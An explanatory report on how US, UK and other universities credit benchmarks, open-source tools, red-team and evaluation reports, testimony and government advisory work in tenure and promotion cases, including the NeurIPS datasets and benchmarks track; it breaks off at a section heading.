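# How benchmarks, software, AI evaluations and policy work count toward academic tenure

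## How a tenure case is decided and where these outputs enter it

Tenure is a permanent academic appointment. Universities in the United States usually grant or refuse it after a probation of about six years, and a professor who does not get it normally has to leave. The decision is based on a dossier containing the candidate's CV, statements and selected works, letters from outside experts, and reports from the committees that review these materials. For most scholars, the main part of the dossier is a list of journal articles, books or, in computer science, refereed conference papers.

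Besides writing papers, many academics who work on AI safety (the study of how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm) spend a good deal of time building test sets for AI systems, writing software for other researchers, reporting on how models behave under attack, or giving evidence to legislatures. Whether this work helps them get tenure depends partly on its quality and partly on where it goes in the dossier and who reads it there.

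### One case, from hiring to the provost

The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, a large public research university, publishes its tenure procedure in detail, and the stages are typical enough to serve as an example. According to the university's *Promotion and Tenure FAQs*, a new assistant professor normally starts with a tenure code of 1, which goes up by one each year. *Communication #9* (2025) requires the department to put the case forward for review in year six. Universities sometimes pause this tenure clock. Worcester Polytechnic Institute (WPI), a technological university in Massachusetts, stops it for a year when a child arrives and also stops it for unpaid leave, according to *Chapter 3* (2025) of its faculty handbook. A WPI professor who fails the review gets one final year of employment.

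Smaller reviews precede the final one. The University of Illinois' *Communication #21* requires departments to review every tenured and tenure-track professor annually, with a formal written review replacing the annual one in the third year. Reviewers have to cover everything that the final decision will cover, with strengths and weaknesses under each heading. Under the university's *Communication #13* (2025), they must be as candid as possible about shortcomings so that the professor can still change course. They may not promise tenure or estimate its likelihood. For someone who builds benchmarks or advises a ministry, the third-year review is probably the first time that the department has to assess that work in writing.

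In the final round, the candidate describes their work by filling in a standard outline and writing a research statement of at most three pages. The department writes its own evaluation of the research, usually concentrating on at least two publications or creative works. It also collects at least five external letters, which are confidential assessments by experts at other institutions. The candidate can suggest letter writers but cannot veto any, and most of the letters must come from people the department chose.

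A committee of tenured professors in the department then votes on the case, and the head of department decides separately whether to endorse it. The same two steps follow at the college (in some cases at a school first) and at campus level. The provost, the university's chief academic officer, makes the final decision on the advice of the campus committee, and the trustees formally grant tenure. The case must be approved at every level. If it is rejected, the candidate can ask for reconsideration, but the next level up checks only whether the procedure was correct.

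Committees above the candidate's own unit generally do not evaluate the work itself, which matters a lot for unusual outputs. At the University of Illinois, they judge how well the department has made its case. So a historian on the campus committee will probably never open a candidate's code repository, and will instead read what five letter writers and a few colleagues wrote about it. If the letter writers and colleagues treated the repository as a side project, nobody further up is likely to correct them.

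Where figures exist, most cases that reach a vote succeed. Physics Today's *When tenure fails* (2023) gives a rate of 96% for Columbia University and more than 90% for the University of Arizona's College of Science between 2008 and 2019. These rates exclude everyone who left before the vote. In a 2012 study that the article cites, Deborah Kaminski and Cheryl Geisler tracked 2,966 assistant professors in science and engineering at 14 US universities, and about 64% were promoted at the university where they started. Some of the others surely left for better jobs, but the gap suggests that a fair amount of the selection happens before the vote, through mid-term reviews and quiet advice. It also suggests that a candidate should find out early how the department values a benchmark or a government report.

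### Promotion in the United Kingdom

Britain has no equivalent of the single up-or-out decision. The *Education Reform Act 1988* created commissioners to make sure that university statutes allowed academic staff to be made redundant. The change applied to anyone appointed or promoted from 20 November 1987. Court (1997), in *Memories of jobs for life*, treats that date as the effective end of such jobs in British universities.

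Promotion is separate from probation, and staff apply for it themselves. The University of Cambridge's *Academic Career Pathways* (2026) allows them to apply while still on probation and to seek promotion by more than one grade. Faculty, school and Vice-Chancellor's committees then assess them on research, teaching and service, much as in the United States. A university can also choose not to run a promotion cycle, as the University of Nottingham (2026) did in 2025/26. A British academic whose outputs puzzle the committee therefore tends to lose time and salary, while an American on the tenure track can lose the job.

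### Research, teaching and service

American universities judge professors on research, teaching and service. Research covers new knowledge, teaching covers courses and supervising students, and service covers committee work, help to the profession and, at many universities, work for the public. A sample letter to referees from the University of Illinois describes a candidate whose time is split 40% research, 40% teaching and 20% service.

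Credit toward tenure does not follow those shares of time. The university generally grants tenure only to candidates with excellent research and a strong record in the other areas. Within limits, greater strength in one area can make up for somewhat less in another. Meg Urry, an astrophysicist at Yale, told Physics Today that most top universities judge candidates by publications, citations, teaching evaluations, letters, prizes, invited talks and grant money. She said most also look at service, but her impression was that it does not count for much. This is one physicist's view, but it is broadly consistent with the Illinois rules.

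This is why an output's weight depends largely on the heading it is listed under. The dossier form at the University of Illinois has lines for books, chapters, journal articles, patents and refereed conference papers, but none for software or datasets, which go under "Other". Candidates may list reports only if scholars in their field normally regard them as an important part of a publication record. They also put an asterisk before every item that went through stringent peer review, so a report without one stands out even when it is listed as a publication. Advice to a government agency most naturally goes under service, as public engagement.

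Candidates can often present the same piece of work as either service or research. If a candidate lists a report for a legislature on how to test AI models as service, it shows good citizenship, but service seldom decides a case. If the candidate presents it in the research statement as publicly engaged research, the department has to discuss it when evaluating the research. The university has a formal route for this, the Publicly Engaged Research Option, for candidates whose record includes a substantial share of work such as policy reports and websites. Two of their five letters come from experts outside academia, for example in government, and carry the same weight as the others. Candidates still need conventional products such as articles, books or grants, and they must sign up at least two calendar years before they submit their materials, which is around the third-year review for a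 professor on the normal schedule.

Time spent on the wrong side of this line can hurt. The cosmologist Sean Carroll, whom the University of Chicago turned down in 2006, believes that writing a textbook figured in the decision. (Carroll also told Physics Today that he does not really know the reasons, which is common, since the deliberations are secret.)

### The outputs, and what each one lacks

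Reviewers rely on five features of a journal article, mostly without noticing. Referees have checked it, named authors take responsibility for it, anyone with library access can read it, the text no longer changes, and databases can count how often other scholars cite it. The typical outputs of AI safety academics each lack at least one of these features.

- Datasets and benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. Researchers at Stanford released HELM, the Holistic Evaluation of Language Models, in November 2022 and went on adding models and tests. It has named authors and a refereed paper but no fixed final version, so the benchmark people use later is not quite the one the referees read.
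- Open-source tools. Neel Nanda released TransformerLens, a software library for examining the inner workings of language models, in 2022. The code had no peer review and changes with each release, and people can use such a library for years without citing it.
- Red-team reports. Red-teaming means deliberately probing a system for harmful behaviour so that its makers can fix it. OpenAI brought in more than 50 outside experts to probe GPT-4 before its release in March 2023. The company thanked them by name, but a reader of the published account cannot tell who found what. An individual red-teamer may have no authorship, no public text of their own and nothing to cite.
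- Evaluation reports. In November 2024 the US and UK AI safety institutes published a joint test of a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institutes were the authors. A contributor to a report like this lacks a byline as well as peer review.
- Technical reports. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, which a Stanford centre issued in August 2021, has citations in abundance. It did not go through a journal, and it has more than 100 authors, which makes any one person's share hard to see.
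- Testimony. Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal gave evidence to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Testimony is public, signed and final. No referee reads it first, and scholars rarely cite it.
- Advisory roles and government posts. Yarin Gal of the University of Oxford became research director of the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. A job like that may leave no text with the holder's name on it, in which case all five features are missing.

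Researchers usually get around the problem by writing a paper about the output. A refereed paper that describes a benchmark goes on the same line of the form as any other conference paper. The credit covers the paper but not three years of maintaining the benchmark afterwards, and this approach does little to earn credit for testimony or a government post.

### Boyer's categories and the three tests

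*Scholarship Reconsidered* (1990), by Ernest Boyer, then president of the Carnegie Foundation for the Advancement of Teaching, is the best-known attempt to widen what universities count as scholarship. Boyer distinguished four kinds. Discovery is original research. Integration connects and interprets existing findings, often across disciplines. Application uses knowledge to address practical problems. Teaching is scholarship when it is done as a form of inquiry. A fifth kind, engagement with communities outside the university, came from a 1996 essay by Boyer, as *Going Public Reconsidered* (2023) recounts. By these definitions, a new red-teaming method is discovery, an evidence review for a ministry is integration, and a testing tool might well be application.

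Wider categories raise the worry that anything a professor does could count as scholarship, which WPI's professors addressed by defining the term. They had complained that the criteria for promotion to full professor were unclear, and in April 2017 they voted in new ones, according to WPI's *A New Approach to Recognizing Faculty Contributions* (2019). The current text, in WPI's *Chapter 4* (2025), recognises all five kinds of scholarship equally and requires any such work to be public, open to critical appraisal, and in a form that other scholars can exchange and use. Lee Shulman had earlier proposed almost the same three tests in *Course Anatomy* for deciding when the design and analysis of a course amounts to scholarship. In the National Academies' *Rethinking Researcher Assessment and Incentives at U.S. Academic Institutions* (2026), Laurie Leshin, a former president of WPI, said the aim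 was to "broaden the bar" without lowering it and reported that promotions rose afterwards.

The three tests govern promotion to full professor, which comes after tenure. WPI's criteria for tenure, in the preceding chapter of the same document, do not include them. The tenure criteria require high-quality scholarship and list examples of evidence, such as peer-reviewed publications, citations, grants and patents. The list is open-ended, so a benchmark could count, but an assistant professor at WPI cannot cite the three tests as the rule for their own tenure case.

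These tests are still useful because they separate serious defects from superficial ones. They require work to be open to critical appraisal, but it need not have been peer reviewed, finalized or cited. A public benchmark with documented scoring therefore passes easily, as does most open-source code. A confidential red-team report fails the first test however good it is, and advice given in a closed meeting fails all three. Testimony is public and open to criticism, but it is less clear whether other scholars can build on it, which probably depends on how much analysis it contains. Passing the tests establishes that an output is scholarship, but not how good it is. The later sections apply these tests to each output.

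### What is known about AI safety academics

There is little direct evidence on how AI safety academics fare at promotion, but there is better evidence on how the field publishes. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, describes a field that does much of its work in companies and non-profits and often skips journals and conferences, in large part because they are slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Many researchers post preprints instead, and some publish first on the forum LessWrong.

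Two of the article's observations bear on the external letters, though it does not discuss tenure. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, said that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment (the part of AI safety concerned with making AI act in accordance with human values) as "very fringe". Letter writers have to be senior, so some will have formed their view of the field during that time. The article also portrays a small community whose members know, fund and work with one another. The University of Illinois discounts letters from close collaborators. It also rejects the argument that only a tiny circle with conflicts of interest can judge a candidate, because it expects work that deserves tenure to have reached a much larger community. That rule could be a problem for a candidate known mainly within AI safety, but should not be for one whose software is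 used across machine learning.

Researchers in the field also disagree about whether academic incentives suit the work. In *The role of academia in AI Safety*, an online forum debate, the opening post calls for more peer-reviewed papers because writing them forces people to offer concrete solutions to concrete problems. One critic replies that the need to publish steers researchers towards whatever they can finish quickly with current systems. Another participant suggests that the community's most useful products may be research agendas, benchmarks and problem statements. These are opinions, unsupported by promotion cases. But if the last suggestion is even partly right, a tenure system that credits only papers would discourage some of the field's more valuable work.

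Given this process, a rough guess is that the candidates at risk are those whose best work is a tool, an evaluation or a year in government, and whose papers alone would not earn them tenure. An assistant professor of computer science who regularly publishes refereed conference papers will probably be judged mainly on those papers, with a widely used benchmark or tool serving as extra evidence of impact.

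## What the written rules say

A candidate whose strongest work is a benchmark or a report for a government needs to know whether the university's rules cover it, and under which heading. These rules appear across faculty handbooks, collective agreements, departmental guidelines and the forms candidates fill in. Nearly all universities list journal articles and books, but fewer list software and few list datasets. Universities tend to treat work for the public as service.

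### Reading a promotion policy

Several documents can apply to the same case, and the department's own is usually the most specific, but some departments don't have one. Alperin, Muñoz Nieves and colleagues (2019), in *How significant are the public dimensions of faculty work*, collected rules from 129 universities in the United States and Canada but obtained documents from individual departments, schools or faculties at only 60. At each of the other 69, at least one professor told the team that no such document existed. When a department has no document, the university-wide text is the only written rule. It has to cover every field from music to computer science, so it is often too general to settle whether a benchmark counts, and senior colleagues decide instead.

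If a policy's list of accepted outputs is open to others it doesn't name, a candidate can submit a benchmark, but nobody is obliged to give it much weight. Among the examples that Alperin and colleagues quote, the College of Business and Economics at Boise State University lists eight kinds of evidence of research, from refereed articles to grants, and allows for others. Memorial University of Newfoundland goes further by letting its committees consider unrefereed papers and even unpublished work in progress.

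How much an output counts depends on other parts of the document. The economics department at the University of Utah ranks research and teaching first and service second, though a candidate's service still has to be adequate. Qualifiers such as "peer-reviewed" or "normally", or a dossier form with no line for an output, can exclude work that the list seemed to admit.

A policy's date is also worth checking. Many of the documents the team collected were undated, and some of the dated ones went back to 2000. If a policy that old leaves out benchmarks, it is probably because nobody thought of them, and a candidate can argue more easily against an oversight than against a deliberate exclusion.

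### Public work usually appears as service

Alperin and colleagues wanted to know how much universities reward work that serves the public. They randomly sampled institutions within each of three types: research universities, master's universities and undergraduate colleges. Between late 2016 and August 2017, they searched websites and sent at least 915 emails to professors, collecting 864 documents that covered 381 academic units. They then searched the documents for particular terms, and counted a university as mentioning a term if any of its documents contained it.

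Some 75% of the universities mentioned "public" and 87% mentioned "community", and at the most research-intensive American universities both figures were 100%. These terms could cover advising governments, but both appeared more often near "service" than near "research". Within 15 words of "public", the team found "service" 1,170 times and "research" 668 times. Near "community", the counts were 4,184 and 1,671. "Community" mostly meant the academic community, so "contributions to the community" may mean committee work.

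Counts like these are a crude measure of what a university values. Part of the gap comes from the phrase "public service", which some universities use as a heading. But the quoted policies support the same reading, since many departments that accept work for a general audience count it outside research.

The result was more mixed when the team searched for specific phrases about involving the public in research, such as "engaged scholarship". At least one appeared at 64% of the universities. Some departments treat such work as research and others as service. Kalamazoo College has an unusually clear rule that scholarship must come directly out of the professor's disciplinary expertise and generate new ways of thinking. By that rule, designing a new test of an AI model and reporting the results to a regulator could count as scholarship, but explaining well-known findings to the same regulator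 would be service.

Even where the research heading is open to public work, the usual measures of success are academic. *Opportunities for review, promotion, and tenure reform* (McKiernan, Alperin and colleagues, 2019) reported that 75% of the research universities mentioned citation metrics and 40% mentioned the journal impact factor (the average number of recent citations to a journal's articles) or a closely related term. Of all the institutions that mentioned it, 87% supported its use and none prohibited it. Only 9% of the research universities referred to impact on the public, according to Niles's slides, *Valuing and evaluating diverse researchers' contributions in research institutions*. Testimony to a legislature has no impact factor, so at most of these universities the candidate has to propose a way to judge it.

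### How often the rules mention datasets and software

*Ten simple rules for recognizing data and software contributions* (Puebla, Ascoli and colleagues, 2024) includes a widely quoted count. Of 57 research-intensive universities, 9 mentioned data in their promotion guidelines and 37 mentioned software.

Puebla's team took the figures from a book chapter that reanalyzed the 864 documents, written by several members of the group that had collected them. McKiernan and colleagues give the chapter's results as ranges across the three types of institution, with 6–16% mentioning data and 36–65% mentioning software. Research universities are at the top of both ranges, at 9 out of 57 (16%) for data and 37 out of 57 (65%) for software, so both words are less common at the other types of institution.

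The group sorted 127 kinds of output into 15 categories, as Niles explains, and credited an institution with a category if it mentioned at least one item in that category. The percentages don't separate software written for research from software written for teaching, such as an interactive course. Some of the mentions were probably of teaching software, since universities mentioned software four times as often as data. If so, fewer than 37 of the 57 had a rule that would help someone who maintains a library for studying language models.

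A mention anywhere in a university's documents was also enough, and the team had as many as 45 unit-level documents from a single university, so one biology department could put its whole university among the nine. About 15% of the life-science units at the research universities mentioned data-related outputs, while no unit in mathematics, the physical sciences or the social sciences did. Computer science is closest to the fields with no mentions. This is a disadvantage for someone who builds a benchmark, which consists largely of data, although a department that accepts "other scholarly products" might well accept one.

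McKiernan and colleagues found that when universities mentioned data or software, they often made clear that these would count for less than traditional publications. Puebla and colleagues likewise describe guidelines that refer to data and software in general terms, while the number and perceived impact of journal papers nearly always outweigh them. Among the exceptions they cite, the University of Maryland mentions data and software in its guidelines for hiring, tenure and promotion, and the University of Calgary mentions them in its section on promotion.

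The documents behind all these figures are about ten years old. Some universities have surely rewritten theirs since, so the share of documents that mention data or software is probably higher today, though it is hard to say by how much.

### Promotion rules in 121 countries

For the rest of the world, the broadest evidence is in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion* (Lim, D’Ippoliti and colleagues, 2025), which covers 532 policies from 121 countries. Of these, 190 academic institutions issued 314, and 58 government agencies issued 218. The researchers gathered the policies between 2016 and 2023 through members and alumni of the Global Young Academy, an international society of early-career scientists, so the sample was not random. The study covers only promotion to full professor, and a university's criteria for tenure can differ from its criteria for that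 promotion, as they do at WPI.

The team recorded whether each policy included any of 30 criteria and weighted each country's results by its number of active researchers. The percentages below therefore estimate the share of researchers who work under a policy with a given criterion, not the share of the 532 policies that include it.

| Criterion | Share of policies, weighted |
|---|---|
| Research outputs of any kind | 97% |
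| Teaching | 93% |
| At least one quantitative measure of research | 92% |
| Funding | 79% |
| At least one qualitative measure of research | 77% |
| Patents | 63% |
| Number of publications | 61% |
| Societal impact | 53% |

Patents came up as often as the number of publications. Other scholars may never cite a patent, but an official examiner has checked it and a committee can count it. Promotion rules can evidently include output other than papers when someone outside the university has vouched for it. Benchmarks and red-team reports have no equivalent official check, which may be part of why universities have been slower to accept them.

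Societal impact is the most promising criterion for someone with policy work. Lim and colleagues class it as qualitative, meaning that candidates describe it or peers assess it. Just over half of the policies included it, so a professor who has helped to write a testing standard for AI models would often have a place to say so. The figure doesn't show how many points, if any, the description would earn. The points system could be an obstacle, because 72% of the sampled policies came with detailed application or evaluation forms that used points, and an output missing from such a form may well score nothing.

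The rules also differ depending on who wrote them. In the richer countries that the study groups as the Global North, 89% of universities' own policies used qualitative measures, compared with 34% of national policies. The second figure is rough because the study had only 24 national policies from these countries. Under a national policy, a department may have little freedom to credit an unusual output, even if its members value it.

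### The advice of the Computing Research Association

Computer scientists have complained for decades that general promotion rules fit them badly. In August 1999 the Computing Research Association, which represents computing departments and laboratories in North America, issued a memo titled *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*. David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman, who prepared it, objected to universities that judged people only by journal articles. Computer scientists preferred conference papers and shared many of their ideas through working software and hardware, which the memo called artifacts.

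Their argument starts from a remark by the computer scientist Fred Brooks. A newly discovered fact about nature is a contribution, however small. But anyone can build something new, so people who build things have to show that their creation is better, for example because it solves a problem faster or does something nobody could do before. For the purposes of tenure, the contribution is the idea that makes the artifact better. Evaluators must connect the candidate's idea to the claimed benefit and judge how large and important that benefit is.

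The memo treats publication as an indirect way of doing this, because the committee relies on referees to have done it already. Letters from peers are the direct way. The letter writers should know the software itself as well as the papers about it, because much of what a complex program does is easier to observe than to describe. They can include competitors, users, industrial colleagues and even collaborators, since the memo accepts some bias in exchange for first-hand knowledge. A department at the University of Illinois couldn't simply follow this advice, because the university discounts letters from close collaborators.

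The memo also cautioned against relying on popularity, because programmers at large companies write widely used software every day without making any academically significant contribution. Downloads don't prove that anyone runs the program, and people can manipulate the numbers. The memo described publications as necessary alongside software, because they relate the work to earlier research and present the measurements.

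In July 2025 the association published new advice, *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (Amato, Daescu and colleagues, 2025). It still calls refereed conferences the primary venue for computing research, but it also lists other high-impact ways to share that research: open-source software, datasets, benchmarks, early dissemination, patents, books and interdisciplinary artifacts such as law briefs. This list is much closer to what AI safety academics produce. The paper also approves of joint appointments with outside organisations and notes that researchers in non-academic laboratories may be uniquely qualified to review a candidate.

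Law briefs are the closest item to policy work on the 2025 document's list, which omits testimony, red-team reports and evaluation reports by a government institute. The list is only a set of examples, so a department could add them. The document also gives no method for deciding whether a particular benchmark is good. The 1999 memo is more useful for that, even though it was written with chips and operating systems in mind. A candidate can reasonably cite the 2025 document to show that the field recognises benchmarks, and use the two jobs in the 1999 memo to organise the evidence for a particular benchmark.

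Both documents are advice, so they affect a tenure case only if a department adopts them or a committee finds them persuasive. The newer one's first author, Nancy Amato, works at the University of Illinois, whose dossier form lists software under "Other". The advice might help most with readers outside computing, who may not know that a benchmark can be a research contribution and could trust the association on this more readily than the candidate.

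### Five ways a rule can treat an output

Most clauses that affect unusual outputs can be ranked by how much credit they give. At the top, an output counts as research by itself. Below that, it counts if it has been peer reviewed, or it counts only as supporting evidence. Lower still, it counts as service, and at the bottom the rules don't mention it. The examples in the table are mostly clauses that Alperin and colleagues quote, and the universities may have changed them since.

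| Treatment | Example | What it would mean for a public report on testing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Counts alone | The University of Windsor includes publicly engaged work under research and accepts non-traditional venues | The candidate can submit the report as research |
| Counts if peer reviewed | The geography and geology department at the University of Southern Mississippi accepts a report to a funding agency if it is innovative and has passed rigorous review | The candidate needs a record of who reviewed it and how |
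| Supporting evidence | The physical sciences division at the University of Wisconsin–Madison lets public engagement strengthen a case but not form its basis | The report helps a candidate who already has enough papers |
| Counts as service | The psychology department at the University of Guelph normally puts trade books and magazine articles under service to the community | A version for general readers probably adds little to the research record |
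| Not mentioned | 48 of the 57 research universities had no mention of data | The candidate has to ask |

None of these examples is from a computer science department, but the same wording can appear in any discipline. The Mississippi clause is especially relevant to AI safety because it covers a report that never went to a journal. The department asks for rigorous review and approval but does not say that a journal must arrange it. It also asks for either a new approach to a problem or an outcome learned from a long and rigorous investigation. A thorough evaluation that a government institute had commissioned and reviewed could meet those conditions, but a short summary of tests that others had run probably could not.

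The Wisconsin division lists public engagement under professional service. Significant service can strengthen a tenure case but "may not serve as the basis" for one. This is fairly generous to a professor with a solid set of papers, but it comes close to ruling out tenure for someone who has spent three years mainly on government advice.

Departments in the same university can also differ. At Guelph, the political science department defines community-engaged scholarship as work with outside partners that leads to scholarly products, which leaves room for a policy report to count as research. The psychology department treats such work as service by default, but lets candidates refer to popular publications in the scholarship part of the dossier where appropriate. Many AI safety academics have joint appointments, for example in computer science and public policy. Which department runs their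 tenure case could matter more than the wording of any one clause.

Rules that don't mention datasets or benchmarks are the hardest to interpret. The department might reject a benchmark, accept one without hesitation, or never have faced the question. Given the counts above, a candidate who works on datasets should expect no mention of them in the rules at most universities and will need to get an answer some other way.

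### When practice differs from the rule

A favourable rule doesn't always help a candidate. Stanford University's School of Medicine removes publication metrics from promotion dossiers so that reviewers have to judge the work itself. But some of its departments still use those metrics earlier, when they choose whom to put forward.

The effect could be large for a candidate with a modest number of papers and a very widely used tool. A committee that reads descriptions instead of counting citations might favor this candidate, but it may never see the case if the department has already compared publication counts. Its members could then truthfully say that metrics played no part in their decision. The same can happen wherever departments informally screen candidates before the vote.

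Niles summarises a survey of 338 faculty at 55 American and Canadian institutions. Respondents rated the total number of publications, the number per year and the name of the journal as most important for promotion. They rated preprints, open access, and blogs and other public outputs as least important. Many junior academics presumably plan their time on that basis, regardless of the written rules.

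Candidates may be too pessimistic about promotion committees. Respondents said they cared most about whether people would read their work, and thought their colleagues cared more about prestige than they did. Older and tenured professors, who are more likely to sit on these committees, placed less weight on prestige and metrics than others did. Committees may be more open-minded than candidates fear, or it may be, as McKiernan and colleagues suggest, that people tend to see themselves in a better light than their peers. The survey can't show which explanation is right, and a candidate can't use either to predict how a particular department will behave.

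In practice, colleagues can also give work more credit than the written rules call for. Computer scientists who use a colleague's software every week may value it highly even if the university's form has no place for it. Committees higher up may never hear about this support, which is a good reason to get the department's view of an output in writing early.

### Questions for the chair in the first year

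The best time to ask is in the first year, before the candidate has committed several years to a tool or agreed to a government post. Waiting until the third-year review can be risky, since half of the probation has passed by then. A chair generally can't promise tenure but can explain how the department reads its own rules. If the chair answers in conversation, the candidate can send a short email summarising the answers and ask the chair to confirm or correct it. This record will be useful if a new chair takes over before year six, though it is not a contract.

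The questions should be about particular outputs. "Does the department value impact?" will get a yes almost anywhere. More useful ones are:

- Which documents govern my case? If the university changes them before my review, which version will apply to me?
- Under which heading would the department put a benchmark, a software library, an evaluation report and testimony? Can part of a project count as research and another part as service?
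- Does an output need peer review to count as research? If a conference has accepted a paper about my benchmark, does any later work on the benchmark count separately? Would review by a government agency be enough for a report?
- How many conventional papers would the department expect alongside this work?
- Does anyone here look at publication counts, citations or journal rankings before deciding whom to put forward, even if those numbers don't go into the dossier?
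- Can people who work at AI companies or government institutes write external letters, and will the department ask the writers specifically about my software and data, as Puebla and colleagues recommend?
- If I can't publish a report, or it appears without my name, what evidence of my contribution would the department accept?
- If I take leave to work for a government, will the tenure clock stop, and will the committee assess what I did there?
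- Has the department put forward anyone in recent years with a record like this, and how did the committees above it respond?

The last question may be the most informative because it is about what the department has done. The chair may not be able to discuss an individual case but can usually say whether one exists. If none does, the candidate would be the first and should ask whether the department would write guidance on such outputs before the third-year review.

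## Datasets and benchmarks

For a benchmark, the usual route to credit is a refereed conference paper, which computing departments already know how to judge.

Until 2021, it was hard to publish papers on datasets and benchmarks at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Vanschoren and Yeung (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, counted fewer than five accepted papers a year that focused on new datasets, and about ten that compared algorithms systematically across many datasets. They partly blamed reviewing rules designed for papers about algorithms. Authors often can't make a dataset anonymous, and referees need to check things that don't arise with an algorithm, such as how the data was collected and whether it will stay available.

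### The NeurIPS track from 2021 to 2025

Joaquin Vanschoren and Serena Yeung launched a separate NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks, with its own reviewing criteria. In his October 2025 slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, Vanschoren explains that new incentives such as alternative metrics are difficult to establish, so the founders used an existing one, the NeurIPS paper. Universities already valued NeurIPS papers, so the founders didn't have to persuade them to value data.

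Submissions to the track have roughly quadrupled since then. The figures below come from the conference's own reports, including *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021), an announcement (NeurIPS, 2022), and fact sheets (NeurIPS, 2023; NeurIPS, 2024). The main-track rate for 2025 is from *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (NeurIPS, 2025).

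| Year | Submitted to the track | Accepted | Track acceptance rate | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | – |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | – |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | – | – | 24.5% |

(The 2023 fact sheet gives 487 submissions for 2022, which would lower that year's rate to 33.5%.)

In 2023 the track accepted a noticeably larger share of its submissions than the main track did, but by 2024 the gap had closed. A candidate with a 2024 paper can reasonably cite that year's rates to a sceptical colleague, but a 2023 paper is probably better supported by other evidence. Acceptance rates are a weak guide to quality because they also depend on who submits.

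NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks papers from 2021 have their own volume, but those from 2022 on are in the main proceedings, according to NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks*. The call for papers from NeurIPS (2022) had also announced separate proceedings for that year, so a colleague who remembers the call may think that a 2022 paper appeared in a lesser publication. Candidates can avoid this misunderstanding by copying the citation from the proceedings site.

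The organisers tightened the rules in 2025. The call from NeurIPS (2025) still allowed single-blind review, in which referees know who the authors are. But it required authors to make their data and code accessible when they submitted the paper, and to describe the data in Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues (2025), in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks*, explained that reviewers had lacked a reliable, standard way to assess datasets. In 2024 the organisers had encouraged but not required Croissant files, which many authors found burdensome to produce. The main hosting platforms now generate them automatically.

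### The 2026 rules

In 2026 NeurIPS renamed the track the Evaluations and Datasets Track. NeurIPS (2026) argues that what researchers measure, and how they interpret it, often shapes their conclusions as much as a model's design does, so it treats evaluation as a research subject in its own right. Its definition of evaluation covers anything used to make evaluative claims about AI systems, including datasets, benchmarks, auditing, red-teaming methods and user studies.

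The new scope suits AI safety well. The track has always accepted dataset audits, and its scope now explicitly includes papers that stress-test earlier evaluations, study why a benchmark no longer separates the best models, or report negative results. A submission doesn't have to introduce a model or beat an earlier result. A researcher can now publish, as a main finding, that a popular honesty test gives misleading scores.

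The call for papers from NeurIPS (2026) follows the main track's requirements and adds some of its own:

- Review is double-blind by default, so authors and referees don't know each other's names. Authors can ask for single-blind review if their paper centres on a dataset that they can't anonymise for scientific or ethical reasons.
- New datasets must be on a dedicated hosting site such as Hugging Face or Dataverse, or on a custom site if the data needs one. Reviewers must be able to reach the data without asking the authors.
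- Authors must submit code if their main contribution is something other people run, such as a benchmark suite or evaluation software. For other papers the organisers only encourage it.
- New datasets need a Croissant file. Since 2026 this has to include information about the data's limitations, possible biases and intended use, as Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, explain.

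These rules can be awkward for a test of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the questions might do harm. The FAQ from NeurIPS (2026) lets authors restrict access only if the public good requires it. They also need an established procedure for granting access that is quick, open to a large section of the public and guaranteed to last many years. Authors may keep some questions private so that developers can't train on them, but the public part has to be the paper's main contribution. A test that only a few approved laboratories may see would probably not qualify, and its author would face the same problems as the author of any restricted report.

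### Whether committees treat the track as equal

There seems to be no published evidence on whether datasets and benchmarks track papers affect tenure votes differently from main-track papers. Most of the existing evidence is about the track itself.

Much of the evidence supports treating papers in the NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks track as equal to main-track papers. They share proceedings, deadlines and a conference programme. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) describes adopting the main track's scoring system and similar procedures for settling disagreements. A news item from a University of Mannheim unit, *Two Papers accepted for NeuRIPS 2025 Datasets and Benchmarks Track*, also presents the papers as equal by giving them the conference's A* rating, the highest in the CORE ranking. However, a department can celebrate a paper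 publicly and still discount it in a tenure case.

A sceptic could question whether the track's reviewing is as rigorous as the main track's. Vanschoren says in his slides that matching the main track's standard was the hardest part of running the track, because its reviewers had less experience. The 2025 chairs thought scores might be higher and closer together than in the main track, because a dataset is seldom technically incorrect and its value is often a matter of opinion. To separate similar papers, they asked senior reviewers to rank them and to justify in detail any paper that scored below the track's average.

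NeurIPS surveyed reviewers for its Datasets and Benchmarks track after the 2025 decisions, and 11% of the 155 who replied said they had judged datasets from the paper alone, without looking at the data. Only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers replied, so the true share could easily be higher or lower. Acceptance doesn't guarantee that every reviewer opened the files, so external letter writers have good reason to open them.

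Candidates can use published reviews to show the committee what the referees checked. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers and the authors' discussion with the reviewers, according to its reviewing guidelines (2026). The guidelines tell reviewers to consider whether another team could re-run the benchmark and whether it fills a meaningful gap. A favourable answer from an anonymous expert is worth quoting in the research statement, particularly for committee members outside computing.

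Most computing departments probably give a recent paper in a datasets and benchmarks track about the same credit as a main-track paper, although individual colleagues may disagree. Higher-level committees are unlikely to know the difference between the tracks unless someone points it out.

### Choices before release

#### A paper or the data alone

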